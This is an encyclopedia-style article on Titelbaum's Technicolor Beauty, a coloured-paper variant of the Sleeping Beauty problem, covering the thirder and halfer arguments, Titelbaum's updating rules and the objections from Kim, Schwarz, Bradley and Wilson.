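# Technicolor Beauty: the coloured-paper version of the Sleeping Beauty problem

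## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the coloured papers

Technicolor Beauty is a thought experiment in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. Michael Titelbaum created it in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (2008) by adding a sheet of red paper and a sheet of blue paper to an older puzzle, the Sleeping Beauty problem. In both puzzles, a woman wakes up without knowing what day it is, and the question is how confident she should be that a fair coin landed heads. Philosophers have disagreed about the older puzzle since 2000. Titelbaum thinks the answer is 1/3 with or without the papers, and that the papers make it easier to see why.

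### The original problem

On Sunday Beauty arrives at a laboratory, where the experimenters tell her what will happen. They will put her to sleep that night and flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will wake her on Monday morning, chat with her and put her back to sleep. If it lands tails, they will do the same on Monday, then erase her memory of waking and wake her again on Tuesday. The two awakenings would feel exactly alike. Beauty is certain of all this and goes to sleep. When she wakes, she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. How confident should she now be that the coin landed heads?

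Adam Elga introduced the problem to philosophers in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). He credits Robert Stalnaker with the name and Arnold Zuboff's unpublished work with the first examples of this kind. Game theorists had already discussed a version in 1997 without settling on an answer. The amnesia drug matters less than it seems to because, as Elga points out, Beauty only has to believe that the experiment works this way.

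Beauty's confidence is expressed as a credence, or degree of belief. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2019) gives the usual scale, on which 1 is complete certainty that a claim is true, 0 is complete certainty that it is false, and 0.5 is neutrality. Heads is the claim that the experimenters' coin lands heads, and Tails is the claim that it lands tails. Everyone agrees that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 on Sunday. Halfers think it should still be 1/2 when she wakes, while thirders think it should then be 1/3.

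The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalization, which sets the new credence in a claim equal to the old credence in it given everything learned since. In practice, this means striking out the cases that the new information excludes and scaling up the rest in proportion. In one of Titelbaum's examples, a woman knows that someone has thrown a fair die, and then hears that the result was odd. Her credence that it was a three started at 1/6. The news excludes two, four and six and leaves the other three results equally likely, so her credence in a three rises to 1/3.

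Beauty's case is harder because some of what changes for her is self-locating. A self-locating claim is a claim about when, where or who one is, such as "today is Monday". Such claims can be true at one time and false at another, but under conditionalization, a claim that becomes certain stays certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives the example of a professor who at about 11:30 is certain that it is not now noon. The professor should lose that certainty as the minutes pass, but conditionalization cannot model the loss. Likewise, Beauty is certain on Sunday that it is not Monday, and when she wakes she no longer is. The problem therefore can't be solved simply by applying conditionalization, which is a large part of why the disagreement has lasted.

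### Elga's argument for one-third

Elga starts from the three situations Beauty might be in when she wakes: the coin lands heads and it is Monday (H1), the coin lands tails and it is Monday (T1), or the coin lands tails and it is Tuesday (T2). Her credences in the three must add up to 1. Elga argues in two steps that they should all be equal, and each step has a premise that someone might dispute.

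Suppose Beauty has just woken and learns that the coin landed tails. She is then in T1 or T2, which feel the same to her and differ only in where she is in the world, not in what the world is like. Elga's premise is that she should then be indifferent between them, giving each a credence of 1/2. It follows that she should give T1 and T2 equal credence even before she learns how the coin landed.

Now suppose she learns instead that it is Monday, so she is in H1 or T1. The experimenters will wake her on Monday whatever the coin does, so they could flip it on Monday night, and Elga assumes that the timing should make no difference to her credence. Beauty would then know that the fair coin has not been flipped yet. Elga's premise is that her credence in Heads should then be 1/2. If so, her credences in H1 and T1 must also have been equal before she learned the day. Her credences in all three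 possibilities are therefore equal and add up to 1, so her credence in Heads on waking is 1/3.

As Elga acknowledges, this is odd because Beauty's credence in Heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 although she has received no new information about what the world is like. She knew on Sunday that she would wake on Monday and that her credence would drop, yet on this view she was right not to lower it in advance. Elga's explanation is that her own position in time had no bearing on the coin on Sunday but does once she wakes, since her credence in Heads should be 1/2 if it is Monday and 0 if it is Tuesday. Her overall credence is the average of those two values, weighted by her credence in each day: 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

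### Lewis's reply and the double-halfers

David Lewis answered Elga in 2001 by arguing for 1/2. Beauty's credence in Heads on Sunday is 1/2, and only new relevant evidence can change a credence. On waking, she gains only the self-locating information that today is Monday or Tuesday, which is not relevant to how the coin lands. So her credence stays at 1/2.

Lewis accepts Elga's indifference between the two Tails awakenings, so he gives H1 a credence of 1/2, and T1 and T2 a credence of 1/4 each. If the experimenters then tell Beauty on Monday night that it is Monday, she can exclude T2, which leaves H1 at 1/2 and T1 at 1/4. Scaling these up to a total of 1 raises her credence in Heads to 2/3. Lewis accepted this result, but it is awkward because the coin might not have been tossed yet, and Beauty would then be 2/3 confident that a future toss of a fair coin will land heads. Ordinarily, one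 should match one's credence to a known chance unless one has special information about the outcome, such as an oracle's prediction. Lewis argued that Beauty does have special information about the future, because she has learned that she is not now in it.

Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, finds this defence hard to reconcile with the argument for 1/2. If learning that it is Monday can be relevant to the coin, then Lewis needs a reason why learning that it is Monday or Tuesday, rather than Sunday, can't be. Both Bostrom and Titelbaum observe that he gives none. Without one, the key premise of the halfer argument is little more than an assertion.

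Bostrom also challenges both sides by making the experiment longer. Suppose that after tails the experimenters wake Beauty on a million further days. By Elga's reasoning, her credence in Heads on waking should be 1/1,000,002. By Lewis's, it should be 1/2 on waking and 1,000,001/1,000,002 once she learns that it is Monday. Bostrom thinks both results are unacceptable. The second looks worse to me, if we can compare them by what Beauty knows. Elga's Beauty thinks it overwhelmingly likely that Monday is long past and the coin has already landed, but Lewis's Beauty is almost certain that the coin will land heads, even though she knows it hasn't been flipped yet.

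Halfers who want to avoid that result can say that Beauty's credence in Heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. They are called double-halfers, and those who follow Lewis in accepting 2/3 are called Lewisian halfers. Bostrom, a double-halfer, argues that learning that it is Monday puts Beauty in a new situation, one she was certain she was not in while she was still wondering about the day. He concludes that she need not then adopt her earlier credence in Heads given Monday, which was 2/3. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, think that 1/3 and 1/2 are both permissible on waking, depending on which measure of accuracy Beauty cares about. But they too hold that if she wakes with 1/2, she should keep it when she learns the day. They call 2/3 implausible but admit that they have no conclusive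 argument against it.

| Beauty's credence in Heads | Thirder | Lewisian halfer | Double-halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On Sunday night | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On waking | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

### The Relevance-Limiting Thesis

Titelbaum is interested in the problem because of a general principle that seems to lie behind the halfer's intuition. According to this principle, the Relevance-Limiting Thesis, learning only self-locating claims never justifies changing a credence in a claim that is not self-locating. The thesis does not apply to a passenger who learns that it is now 6 p.m., because she also learns that her flight lands after 6 p.m. That claim is not self-locating, and it may well make her more confident that the crew will serve dinner. By contrast, Titelbaum imagines someone at home alone in the dark, watching a film that she knows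 by heart. As it runs, she learns only that time has passed, and it seems that her opinions about the rest of the world should not change.

The Sleeping Beauty problem tests the thesis because it can be set up in the same way. Titelbaum has Beauty study the room so thoroughly on Sunday that nothing in it can surprise her on Monday. If she ought to lower her credence in Heads anyway, the thesis is false.

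Even Lewis's position conflicts with the thesis. Between Monday morning and Monday night, his Beauty learns only what day it is, yet she raises her credence in Heads from 1/2 to 2/3. (Titelbaum thanks Darren Bradley for this point, and Bostrom makes a similar one.) Only the double-halfer's column in the table, which is 1/2 throughout, is consistent with the thesis. *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* still defends a closely related view, that essentially indexical information, the kind that one can express only with words like "I" and "now", is never evidence about non-indexical matters.

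### Red paper, blue paper

Technicolor Beauty is the original problem with one addition. On Sunday, a friend of Beauty's on the experimental team agrees to do her a favour. While the others flip the coin, the friend will go into another room and roll a fair die, whose result is independent of the coin's. If the die comes up odd, the friend will put a red paper where Beauty is sure to see it when she wakes on Monday, and on Tuesday will replace it with a blue one, which she is sure to see if she wakes that day. If the die comes up even, the friend will use blue on Monday and red on Tuesday. Beauty is certain that her friend will do as promised. She falls asleep and later wakes, unsure of the day, and sees a coloured paper.

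Kenny Easwaran suggested the coloured papers to Titelbaum. In a 2005 article, Kierland and Monton had already described a version in which Beauty wears blue pyjamas on one day and red on the other, in an order she does not know. They wanted to show that the puzzle does not depend on her having the same experience twice. A Beauty who wakes in blue knows that her other awakening, if there is one, is in red, but she has learned nothing about which day it is, and Kierland and Monton judged that nothing essential had changed. Titelbaum used the colours to give Beauty a fixed description of the day she is in, "the red paper day", to replace "today", which refers to different days at different times. His formal derivation of 1/3 rests on that replacement.

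The calculation itself needs very little machinery. On Sunday there are four ways for the coin and the die to come out, and Beauty should give each of them a credence of 1/4:

| | Die odd: red Monday, blue Tuesday | Die even: blue Monday, red Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads**: wakes on Monday only | sees red only (1/4) | sees blue only (1/4) |
| **Tails**: wakes on both days | sees red, then blue (1/4) | sees blue, then red (1/4) |

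Suppose that Beauty wakes and sees red. She sees a red paper at some point in all four cases except heads-and-even, where the red paper goes up on Tuesday while she is asleep. So she rules out only that case. The remaining three were equally likely and still are, so each has probability 1/3. Only one of them is a Heads case, so her credence in Heads should be 1/3. If she sees blue, she rules out heads-and-odd instead, and her credence in Heads should again be 1/3.

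This argument does not use Elga's two disputed premises. Beauty does not have to divide her credence between Monday and Tuesday, or decide what she would think if she knew that it was Monday. She uses only the fairness and independence of the coin and the die, as she understood them on Sunday, and the fact that she wakes on the red paper day.

Seeing either colour leads Beauty to a credence of 1/3 in Heads, and she knows on Sunday that she will see at least one of them. Her Sunday credence can still differ from 1/3 because the two possibilities overlap. If the coin lands tails she sees both colours, so "I wake on the red paper day" and "I wake on the blue paper day" are each true in three cases out of four, and both are true in two. Her Sunday credence would have to be an average of the two later values only if she were certain to see exactly one colour.

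That answers the worry about the arithmetic, but there is another about the evidence. Beauty was bound to see some colour whenever she woke, whichever way the coin fell, so it is fair to ask whether she should use the colour she happens to see to rule out a case. It is also unclear how far the answer applies to the original problem. The papers let Beauty learn something on waking that is not self-locating, namely that she wakes on the red paper day, and she learns nothing of that kind in the original. A believer in the Relevance-Limiting Thesis could therefore accept 1/3 for the coloured case and keep 1/2 for the plain one, unless Titelbaum can show that the papers do not change the right credence in Heads.

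## Titelbaum's derivation of one-third

Beauty conditionalizes when she sees the red paper and rules out one of the four combinations of coin and die. It is not obvious that she may do this, because on waking she is also no longer certain what day it is. Titelbaum therefore develops two rules to replace conditionalization and tests them on less contentious cases before applying them to Beauty.

### Olga's clock

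In one of these cases, Olga wakes in the morning to find her clock blinking "6 a.m." She can tell from the blinking that the clock reset during the night, but she is certain that it is off by no more than a few hours, so she is also certain that it is not yet afternoon. She goes back to sleep. When she wakes again, the clock is blinking "2 p.m." How confident should she be that it is now afternoon?

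Under conditionalization, Olga's new credence in "it is now afternoon" should equal her earlier credence in it given everything she has learned since. That includes "the clock now reads 2 p.m.", which she was certain was false when she first woke. A credence given something with credence 0 is undefined, because calculating it means dividing by zero. So the rule leaves Olga with no credence that it is afternoon, and it makes all her other credences undefined for the same reason.

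Olga can still reach a sensible credence by asking herself, as she drifts off, how likely it is to be afternoon the second time she wakes, given that the clock then reads 2 p.m. Her answer should be her credence when she wakes the second time and sees that reading. Titelbaum's two rules are meant to yield this credence.

The first is Limited Conditionalization. Write C₁ for the set of sentences of which someone is certain at one time, C₂ for the set at a later time, and P₁ and P₂ for the person's credences at those times. Then, for any sentence x:

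If C₁ ⊆ C₂, then P₂(x) = P₁(x | everything in C₂ that is not in C₁).

The condition C₁ ⊆ C₂ means that the person is still certain of everything they were certain of before. The rule is ordinary conditionalization when this condition holds and requires nothing otherwise.

Titelbaum shows that it would be a mistake to suspend conditionalization only when a sentence goes from certainly true to certainly false, or back. Suppose we describe Olga's case with "it is now afternoon" and some sentences about her first and second wakings, but leave out "the clock now reads 2 p.m." Then no sentence goes from one extreme to the other, since "it is now afternoon" only rises from 0 to something uncertain. This weaker restriction would therefore let Olga conditionalize, and she would remain certain that it was not afternoon while looking at a clock that read 2 p.m.

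Limited Conditionalization avoids the absurd results, but only by giving no answer about Olga at all. The second rule, the Proper Expansion Principle, recovers one. It concerns models, where a model is a choice of times and sentences with which to represent a story, together with what the person is certain of at each time. Suppose that a larger model adds sentences to a smaller one. The larger model is a proper expansion if, for every sentence y in it and every time t, the smaller model has a sentence x such that

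Pₜ(x ≡ y) = 1.

In words, at time t the person is certain that x and y are either both true or both false. Under the Proper Expansion Principle, every result of the smaller model then also holds in the larger one. The matching sentence can differ from one time to another, which allows the principle to apply to sentences with words like "now".

The first time she wakes, Olga can safely replace "now" with "at Olga's first waking", and the second time with "at Olga's second waking". So each self-locating sentence about her has a partner at each time that is not self-locating. We can delete the self-locating sentences and work with what remains, where Olga loses no certainties. Limited Conditionalization then gives:

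P₂(it is afternoon at the second waking) = P₁(it is afternoon at the second waking | the clock reads 2 p.m. at the second waking).

By the Proper Expansion Principle, this also holds in the full model, where Olga is certain that the second waking is happening now. The left-hand side is therefore also her credence that it is now afternoon. This is the answer she would have given as she was falling asleep.

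### What the red paper supplies

The method requires a description that the person is certain picks out the present time and no other. On Sunday, Beauty can use "Sunday". When she wakes in the original problem, she has no such description. "Monday" and "the first day on which I wake" might both be wrong, and "the day on which I wake" picks out two days if the coin landed tails.

Because of this, we can't remove "today is Monday" from a model of her waking. If Heads is the only other sentence, there are four candidates to match it: Heads, its negation, something trivially true and something trivially false. Namjoong Kim (2015), in *Titelbaum's Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty*, checks that on waking Beauty is not certain that any of the four matches. But if the sentence stays in, she loses her Sunday certainty that today is not Monday, so Limited Conditionalization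 does not apply. The two rules therefore support neither side when applied directly to the original problem. Alastair Wilson (2014), in a review of *Quitting Certainties*, the book in which Titelbaum later developed the theory, reads Titelbaum as saying that the controversy has lasted because of this missing description.

The coloured paper supplies the description "the red paper day", meaning the day on which the red paper is on display, whether or not Beauty is awake to see it. When she wakes and sees red, she is certain that today is the red paper day. On Sunday she could already think about that day, though she didn't know whether it would be Monday or Tuesday.

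### The derivation

Suppose that Beauty wakes on Monday and sees red (the reasoning for blue is the same). Titelbaum models her with one self-locating sentence, "today is Monday", and three others:

- Heads
- Monday is the red paper day
- Beauty is awake on the red paper day

On Sunday she is certain that "today is Monday" is false, so any contradiction matches it. On waking, she is certain that it is true just in case Monday is the red paper day. It therefore has a partner at both times, and we can delete it. Among the sentences that remain, Beauty loses no certainties. She gains "I am awake on the red paper day" and something that follows from it, that if the coin landed heads then Monday is the red paper day. Writing P₀ for her credences on Sunday, P₁ for those on waking, and Red for "I am awake on the red paper day", we get:

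P₁(Heads) = P₀(Heads | Red).

The rest is probability theory. If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on both days, so she is certain to be awake on the red one: P₀(Red | Tails) = 1. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday, and she is awake on the red paper day only if the die came up odd: P₀(Red | Heads) = 1/2. By Bayes's theorem:

P₁(Heads) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

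The exact figure depends on the coin and the die both being fair, but a weaker result doesn't. Let h be Beauty's credence on Sunday in Heads, and r her credence that Monday is the red paper day given Heads. Then:

P₁(Heads) = rh / (rh + 1 − h).

This is smaller than h whenever r is less than 1 and h is strictly between 0 and 1. So Beauty's credence in Heads must fall as long as she was unsure on Sunday about the coin and about the order of the papers. How far it falls depends on r. If she thought the die was loaded to give the red paper a 9/10 chance of going up on Monday, seeing red would lower her credence only from 1/2 to 9/19, or about 0.47, while seeing blue would lower it to 1/11.

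Titelbaum gets from the weaker result to 1/3 by matching Beauty's credences to the known chances of the coin and the die, but only on Sunday. The restriction matters because Elga and Lewis disagree about whether Beauty has special information about the coin on Monday night, whereas nobody thinks she has any on Sunday. The derivation doesn't use betting arguments, long-run frequencies or Elga's principle of indifference. Wilson explains that the die replaces that principle, because a second event with a known 50-50 chance fixes the number. Wilson finds the argument convincing.

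### The route through Monday night

Titelbaum also reaches the weaker result without coloured papers. He follows Elga in having the experimenters tell Beauty what day it is before she goes back to sleep. "Today is Monday" cannot change from true to false between Monday morning and Monday night, so Beauty can conditionalize on it. Her credence in Heads must then rise, because she can exclude Tuesday, when she would be awake only after tails. She knows what day it is on both Sunday night and Monday night, so the self-locating sentences can be left out when comparing those two times, and she has learned nothing else that bears on the coin. Her credence in Heads on Monday night should therefore be the same as on Sunday night, which means it must have been lower on Monday morning. Getting from there to 1/3 still requires Elga's principle of indifference. Wilson adds that one might worry about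 combining the results of two separate models, which the coloured papers make unnecessary.

Titelbaum argues that the amnesia drug doesn't undermine either route. Frank Arntzenius has described cases in which conditionalization fails because someone forgets something, or merely suspects having forgotten it, but Titelbaum replies that in those cases the person loses a certainty. When Beauty wakes on Monday, the threat of amnesia keeps her from becoming certain of some things, such as that this is her first awakening, but it doesn't take away any certainty she had on Sunday. One can also remove the drug from the story. If, after tails, the experimenters wake Beauty once and at the same time wake a perfect copy of her in an identical room, she will be unsure who she is instead of what day it is, and the problem will have the same structure.

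In *Quitting Certainties* (2013), Titelbaum replaced Limited Conditionalization with a rule that also covers forgetting. Martin Smith (2013), in another review of the book, states it as follows:

P₂(x | certainties lost since time 1) = P₁(x | certainties gained since time 1).

Under the new rule, someone who sees a die land on six and has forgotten the result a year later should return to a credence of 1/6 that it was a six. Smith objects that memories usually fade gradually, while the rule makes the credence drop from 1 to 1/6 as soon as the person stops being certain, unless other relevant certainties remain. This is a limitation, but it doesn't affect Technicolor Beauty, because once "today is Monday" is removed from the model, she loses no certainties and the new rule reduces to the old one.

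### Grounds for the Proper Expansion Principle

The derivation depends on the step that removes "today is Monday" and later puts it back. Titelbaum defends that step mainly by showing that his framework gives the agreed answer in every story he has tried where people agree about what is rational. He also proves that the principle behind the step follows from his other rules when the person loses no certainties, and for any result about a single time.

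Suppose that someone is certain throughout that Bruce Wayne is Batman, and learns that Batman has found the Joker's hideout. Adding sentences about Bruce Wayne to the model lets her express what she knows in new words, but gives her no new evidence about whether anyone will catch the Joker. Titelbaum thinks that "today" works in much the same way. Each day it is another name for that day's date, so adding it to a model should make no difference to someone's opinion about, say, greenhouse gases.

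That last step is an analogy, because the proof does not cover words that change what they refer to, and Titelbaum needs the principle for those words. He says he doesn't want to put much weight on the analogy. The remaining support is that the principle has succeeded in cases where the answer is agreed, and a single clear failure could overturn that support.

*Updating as Communication* (Sarah Moss, 2012) identified a failure of Titelbaum's principle for carrying results from a smaller model to a larger one. Kim reports that Titelbaum responded in *Quitting Certainties* by restricting the principle to smaller models that contain no self-locating sentences. A simple case, not Moss's own, shows why the restriction was needed. Someone is 70% confident that a timer keeps a lamp on in the morning and off in the afternoon, and 30% confident that it does the reverse. She always knows what time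 it is but can't see the lamp. Her credence that the lamp is on now should be 0.7 in the morning and 0.3 in the afternoon. But in a model whose only sentence is "the lamp is on now", she is never certain of that sentence or its negation, so she loses no certainties, and Limited Conditionalization keeps her credence at 0.7 all day. Because she knows the time, "the timer keeps the lamp on in the morning" is equivalent for her to "the lamp is on now" in the morning and to its negation in the afternoon. The original principle would therefore carry the mistake into a larger model that includes sentences about the timer. The revised principle would not, because "the lamp is on now" is self-locating.

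The coloured-paper derivation still works under the revised principle, since its smaller model contains only sentences about the coin, the order of the papers and whether Beauty is awake on the red paper day. The derivation that goes through Monday night is less secure. Bostrom objects that on Monday night Beauty learns both that it is Monday and that someone has told her so today. In 2008 Titelbaum answered by adding the second sentence to the model and using the Proper Expansion Principle to show that it made no difference. Read strictly, the revised principle no longer supports this answer, because the smaller model in that argument contains "today is Monday", which is self-locating. The answer still works if the principle allows sentences that can't change their truth value during the story, and Titelbaum remarks that this one behaves like a sentence that is not self-locating.

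### Kim's Wednesday

Kim argues that a very small change to the story turns Titelbaum's theory into an argument for halfers. If Beauty learns on Monday night what day it is, the theory supports the thirder. Suppose instead that she also wakes on Wednesday and knows that it is Wednesday. One model connects Sunday with Wednesday, and another connects Monday morning with Wednesday. Her credence in Heads changes in neither model, so it must be the same on Monday morning as on Sunday, which is the halfer's answer. Kim thinks the two stories are too alike to justify different answers, so we should reject the theory. The revision prompted by Moss does not answer this objection, because Kim's smaller model contains no self-locating sentences either.

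Titelbaum replied in the same journal that Kim's model of Monday and Wednesday leaves out "today is Monday". On Monday morning Beauty is unsure whether that sentence is true, and the model contains no sentence that she is certain has the same truth value. Once we add "today is Monday", the Proper Expansion Principle no longer applies, so it cannot support the claim that her credence stays the same from Monday to Wednesday. Titelbaum distrusts any result that disappears when one adds a sentence to the model. This is a good policy because a model that is too small can give almost any answer. A model of Technicolor Beauty whose only sentence is Heads would leave her credence at 1/2 because it cannot represent what she learns from the coloured paper.

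Kim anticipates a reply of this kind and doubts that we can require a model to include everything that Beauty might think about. Suppose that she wakes knowing that it is Monday, but not whether it is 8 a.m. If we add "it is now 8 a.m. on Monday", the method stops working even in this easy case. A simple remedy is to add "Beauty wakes at 8 a.m. on Monday" as well. As she wakes, she is certain that the two sentences have the same truth value, so we can delete the self-locating one as before. In Kim's Wednesday story, no such equivalent is available for "today is Monday".

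The coloured papers also give a more direct reason to doubt that Beauty's credence should stay the same from Monday to Wednesday. In *Mike Titelbaum on Shifting and Sleeping Beauty*, Wolfgang Schwarz suspected a contradiction: if we start from Sunday, Beauty's credence in Heads on Wednesday should be 1/2, but if we start from Monday, it seems it should be 1/3. Titelbaum replied in the comments that Beauty knows more on Wednesday than she did on Monday. His example was a light that dims on one of the days, but red paper works just as well. When Beauty sees red on Monday, three cases are possible: Heads with red on Monday, Tails with red on Monday, and Tails with red on Tuesday. On Wednesday she remembers red from the last day she woke. That rules out Tails with red on Monday, because she would then have woken to blue on Tuesday and would remember blue. One Heads case and one Tails case remain,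 so her credence returns to 1/2. Schwarz accepted that there was no contradiction.

### Experiences that happen sooner or later

One of Schwarz's two further complaints is that Titelbaum's method requires Beauty to be certain that no other awakening fits her description of this one. Schwarz thinks a rational person should always leave some chance that a future moment will be indistinguishable from the present. If so, the method never strictly applies. Titelbaum treats such certainties as simplifying assumptions, not as something real people should have. Even so, it is awkward that the method gives Beauty a precise answer if she is certain that her friend will put up the papers as promised, but no answer if she is only 99.99% sure.

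The other, deeper complaint concerns a theory on which you will have every humanly possible experience exactly once in your life. Whatever you experience tomorrow morning, you were bound to experience it at some point if the theory is true, but might never have experienced it if the theory is false. By Titelbaum's method, your credence in the theory should therefore go up. The same is true of each new experience, so your confidence in this bizarre theory should keep rising for as long as you live. Schwarz takes this as a reason to prefer a different rule, on which you ask only what you expected to find at the next moment when new information arrived. That rule gives 1/2 for Sleeping Beauty.

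Titelbaum objected to Schwarz's rule in the comments. If such a rule used a fixed interval, such as five minutes, then someone who entered a sensory deprivation tank at noon would have to be certain at 12:05 that it was 12:05, despite having no way to tell how much time had passed. Schwarz's rule instead uses "the next point" at which information arrives, and Titelbaum said he didn't really understand what that meant. He did not take up the theory of every experience, which is a difficult case for him because its reasoning is so close to Beauty's. Whichever colour she sees, she was certain to see it at some point given Tails but not given Heads, so she becomes more confident of Tails.

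## The reply that the colour is no evidence about the coin

The theory of every experience guarantees that you will have a given experience at some time, but not that you will have it now. In *Confirmation in a Branching World*, Darren Bradley (2010) uses the same distinction to object to Technicolor Beauty. If the coin lands tails, Beauty is certain to see red at some point, but not necessarily on this awakening. Bradley, a Lewisian halfer, thinks her credence in Heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and stay at 1/2 after she sees the paper.

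### Nets and urns

Bradley starts with an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a netful of fish from a lake, and every fish is longer than six inches. Once we know that anything smaller slips through the holes in the net, the catch is no longer evidence that all the fish in the lake are that long, because it would have looked the same whatever else lived there.

The net is part of an observation selection procedure, the process that determines which of the possible observations a person makes. Bradley uses two kinds. A random procedure gives every member of a population an equal chance of being picked. A procedure biased towards a property is certain to pick something with that property if the population contains any.

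To see the difference, suppose a fair coin decides what goes into an urn. After tails, the urn contains one big ball and one small one. After heads, it contains one ball, whose size is decided by a second fair coin. You shake the urn until a ball comes out, and it is small. If the opening is too narrow for a big ball, you were certain to get a small one after tails but had only a 1/2 chance after heads, so tails is now twice as likely as heads. If both sizes fit through and either ball was equally likely to come out after tails, the chance of getting a small one was 1/2 in both cases, and you have learned nothing about the first coin. With either opening, you know that the urn contained a small ball, but what you should infer about the first coin depends on the opening.

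### Two descriptions of what Beauty learns

Bradley's version of Technicolor Beauty has a second coin instead of a die. After heads, the second coin determines whether the one paper Beauty sees is red or blue. After tails, she sees red on one day and blue on the other, with no correlation between colour and day. The odds are the same as in Titelbaum's version.

On Bradley's reading, Titelbaum takes Beauty's evidence to be that there is an awakening on which she sees red. This has probability 1/2 given Heads and 1 given Tails, which lowers her credence in Heads to 1/3. Bradley accepts those probabilities but thinks this description leaves out part of her evidence. Beauty has also learned that *today's* paper is red, and she knows how she came to see it. If the coin landed tails, she wakes twice, once with each colour, and has no more reason to expect red today than the other colour. Her full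 evidence therefore has probability 1/2 given either Heads or Tails.

The table compares the possibilities for someone whose credence in Heads starts at 1/2:

| What Beauty learns | Probability given Heads | Probability given Tails | New credence in Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| I see red on some awakening | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Today's paper is red (random procedure) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Today's paper is red (procedure biased towards red) | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
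| Today's paper is blue (procedure biased towards red) | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom two rows describe a different experiment, in which the experimenters wake Beauty after tails only on the day with the red paper. Seeing red would then support Tails, but seeing blue would rule it out. Bradley argues that both colours could support Tails only if the procedure were biased towards both at once. That is impossible when Beauty sees only one of the two papers and can't remember the other.

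Weaker kinds of bias don't help either. Let q be Beauty's credence, just before she looks, that today's paper is red given Tails. If her credence in Heads is then 1/2, it becomes 1/(1 + 2q) if she sees red and 1/(3 − 2q) if she sees blue. With q at 1/2, both are 1/2. With q at 0.99, they are about 0.34 and 0.98. No value of q makes both less than 1/2, because she is about to see exactly one colour, and so her credence before looking must be an average of the two she might have afterwards. This doesn't apply on Sunday, because she will see both colours if the coin lands Tails.

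### Whether waking is evidence

All of this assumes that Beauty's credence in Heads is 1/2 just before she sees the paper. Bradley (2012) defends that assumption with the same kind of argument in *Four Problems about Self-Locating Belief*. On waking, Beauty learns that she is awake today. She could not have observed a day that she slept through, so the procedure is biased towards days on which she is awake. There is at least one such day whichever way the coin lands, so her evidence has probability 1 given Heads and given Tails, and her credence should stay at 1/2.

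Bradley is arguing against Terence Horgan and Ruth Weintraub, who think that waking is itself evidence for Tails. Joel Pust had already objected, in *Horgan on sleeping beauty* (2008), that Horgan's account neglects important facts about epistemic probability. His reason, given in *Sleeping beauty, evidential support and indexical knowledge* (2013), is that an epistemic probability is a rational degree of belief in some possible situation, and there is no possible situation in which Beauty should doubt that she is awake now. The probability of "I am awake now" is therefore always 1, so she cannot update on it.

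Lennart Ackermans (2024) gives a thirder's answer to Pust's objection in *Sleeping Beauty*. He supposes that Beauty has a lucid dream on both Monday and Tuesday mornings, however the coin lands. While dreaming, she knows that she is in the laboratory but not which day it is, and she gives a credence of 1/4 to each combination of coin result and day. When the experimenters wake her, she rules out Heads-and-Tuesday, and her credence in Heads falls to 1/3. The objection doesn't apply to the dreaming Beauty, because she is conscious but not certain that anyone will wake her that day.

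Ackermans thinks that the original Beauty should reason as though she had been dreaming. A halfer can reply that the dream changes the selection procedure. The dreamer would observe something on both days, so she might have found herself in Heads-and-Tuesday. The original Beauty would observe nothing on Tuesday if the coin landed Heads. Bradley's model supports 1/2 only if we leave out the days she sleeps through, and a thirder has no reason to grant that. Bradley claims only to have blocked the straightforward argument from being awake, and leaves open that waking might support Tails in some other way.

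### Wilson's response

Alastair Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, accepts most of Bradley's analysis of the colours but finds a gap in it. A procedure that isn't biased towards both colours need not be random, since it could be biased towards red alone, or pick red 99% of the time. Bradley fills the gap with Elga's principle that the two Tails awakenings deserve equal credence, though he includes his defence of it "against my better judgment", because he thinks his main criticism works without it. Wilson prefers to appeal to symmetry. If nothing about the set-up favours either colour, it would be arbitrary for Beauty to expect one more than the other.

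How much this premise assumes depends on a detail that Wilson gets wrong. In Wilson's description of the case, Beauty always sees red on Monday and blue on Tuesday if the coin lands tails. Bradley (2014), in a reply also called *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, calls this a slip, which Wilson confirmed, and has a further fair coin settle the order. Suppose that Beauty's credence that it is Monday, given Tails, is m. With a random order, her credence that today's paper is red, given Tails, is

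m × 1/2 + (1 − m) × 1/2 = 1/2,

whatever m is. With the fixed order it would simply be m, and she would need something like Elga's principle to make it 1/2. So in the case that Bradley intended, the fairness of the coins is enough to make the colour neutral, and he didn't need the principle he was reluctant to rely on.

Wilson therefore grants that seeing the paper should not change Beauty's credence in Heads, but thinks that it should already be 1/3 before she opens her eyes. Wilson's reason is that she has lost knowledge she had on Sunday. She knew then what day it was and that she had no special information about the coin, so she had to match her credence to its chance. On waking, she no longer knows either of these things. It might be Tuesday, in which case the coin must have landed tails and her being awake today is special information about it. She may therefore depart from 1/2, and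 she should move towards Tails because she has special information only if the coin landed tails. Wilson relies on Elga's argument for the exact figure. If she then learns that it is Monday, she regains the lost knowledge and should return to 1/2.

### Whether the objection reaches Titelbaum

Bradley's argument clearly works against someone who wakes with a credence of 1/2 in Heads and drops to 1/3 on seeing the paper. As Wilson points out, such a person would have to drop to 1/3 on seeing anything she was not guaranteed to see, such as the pattern of the clouds outside her window. Wilson calls this an unattractive position for a thirder, and thinks Bradley has also undermined Titelbaum's view as Bradley reconstructs it.

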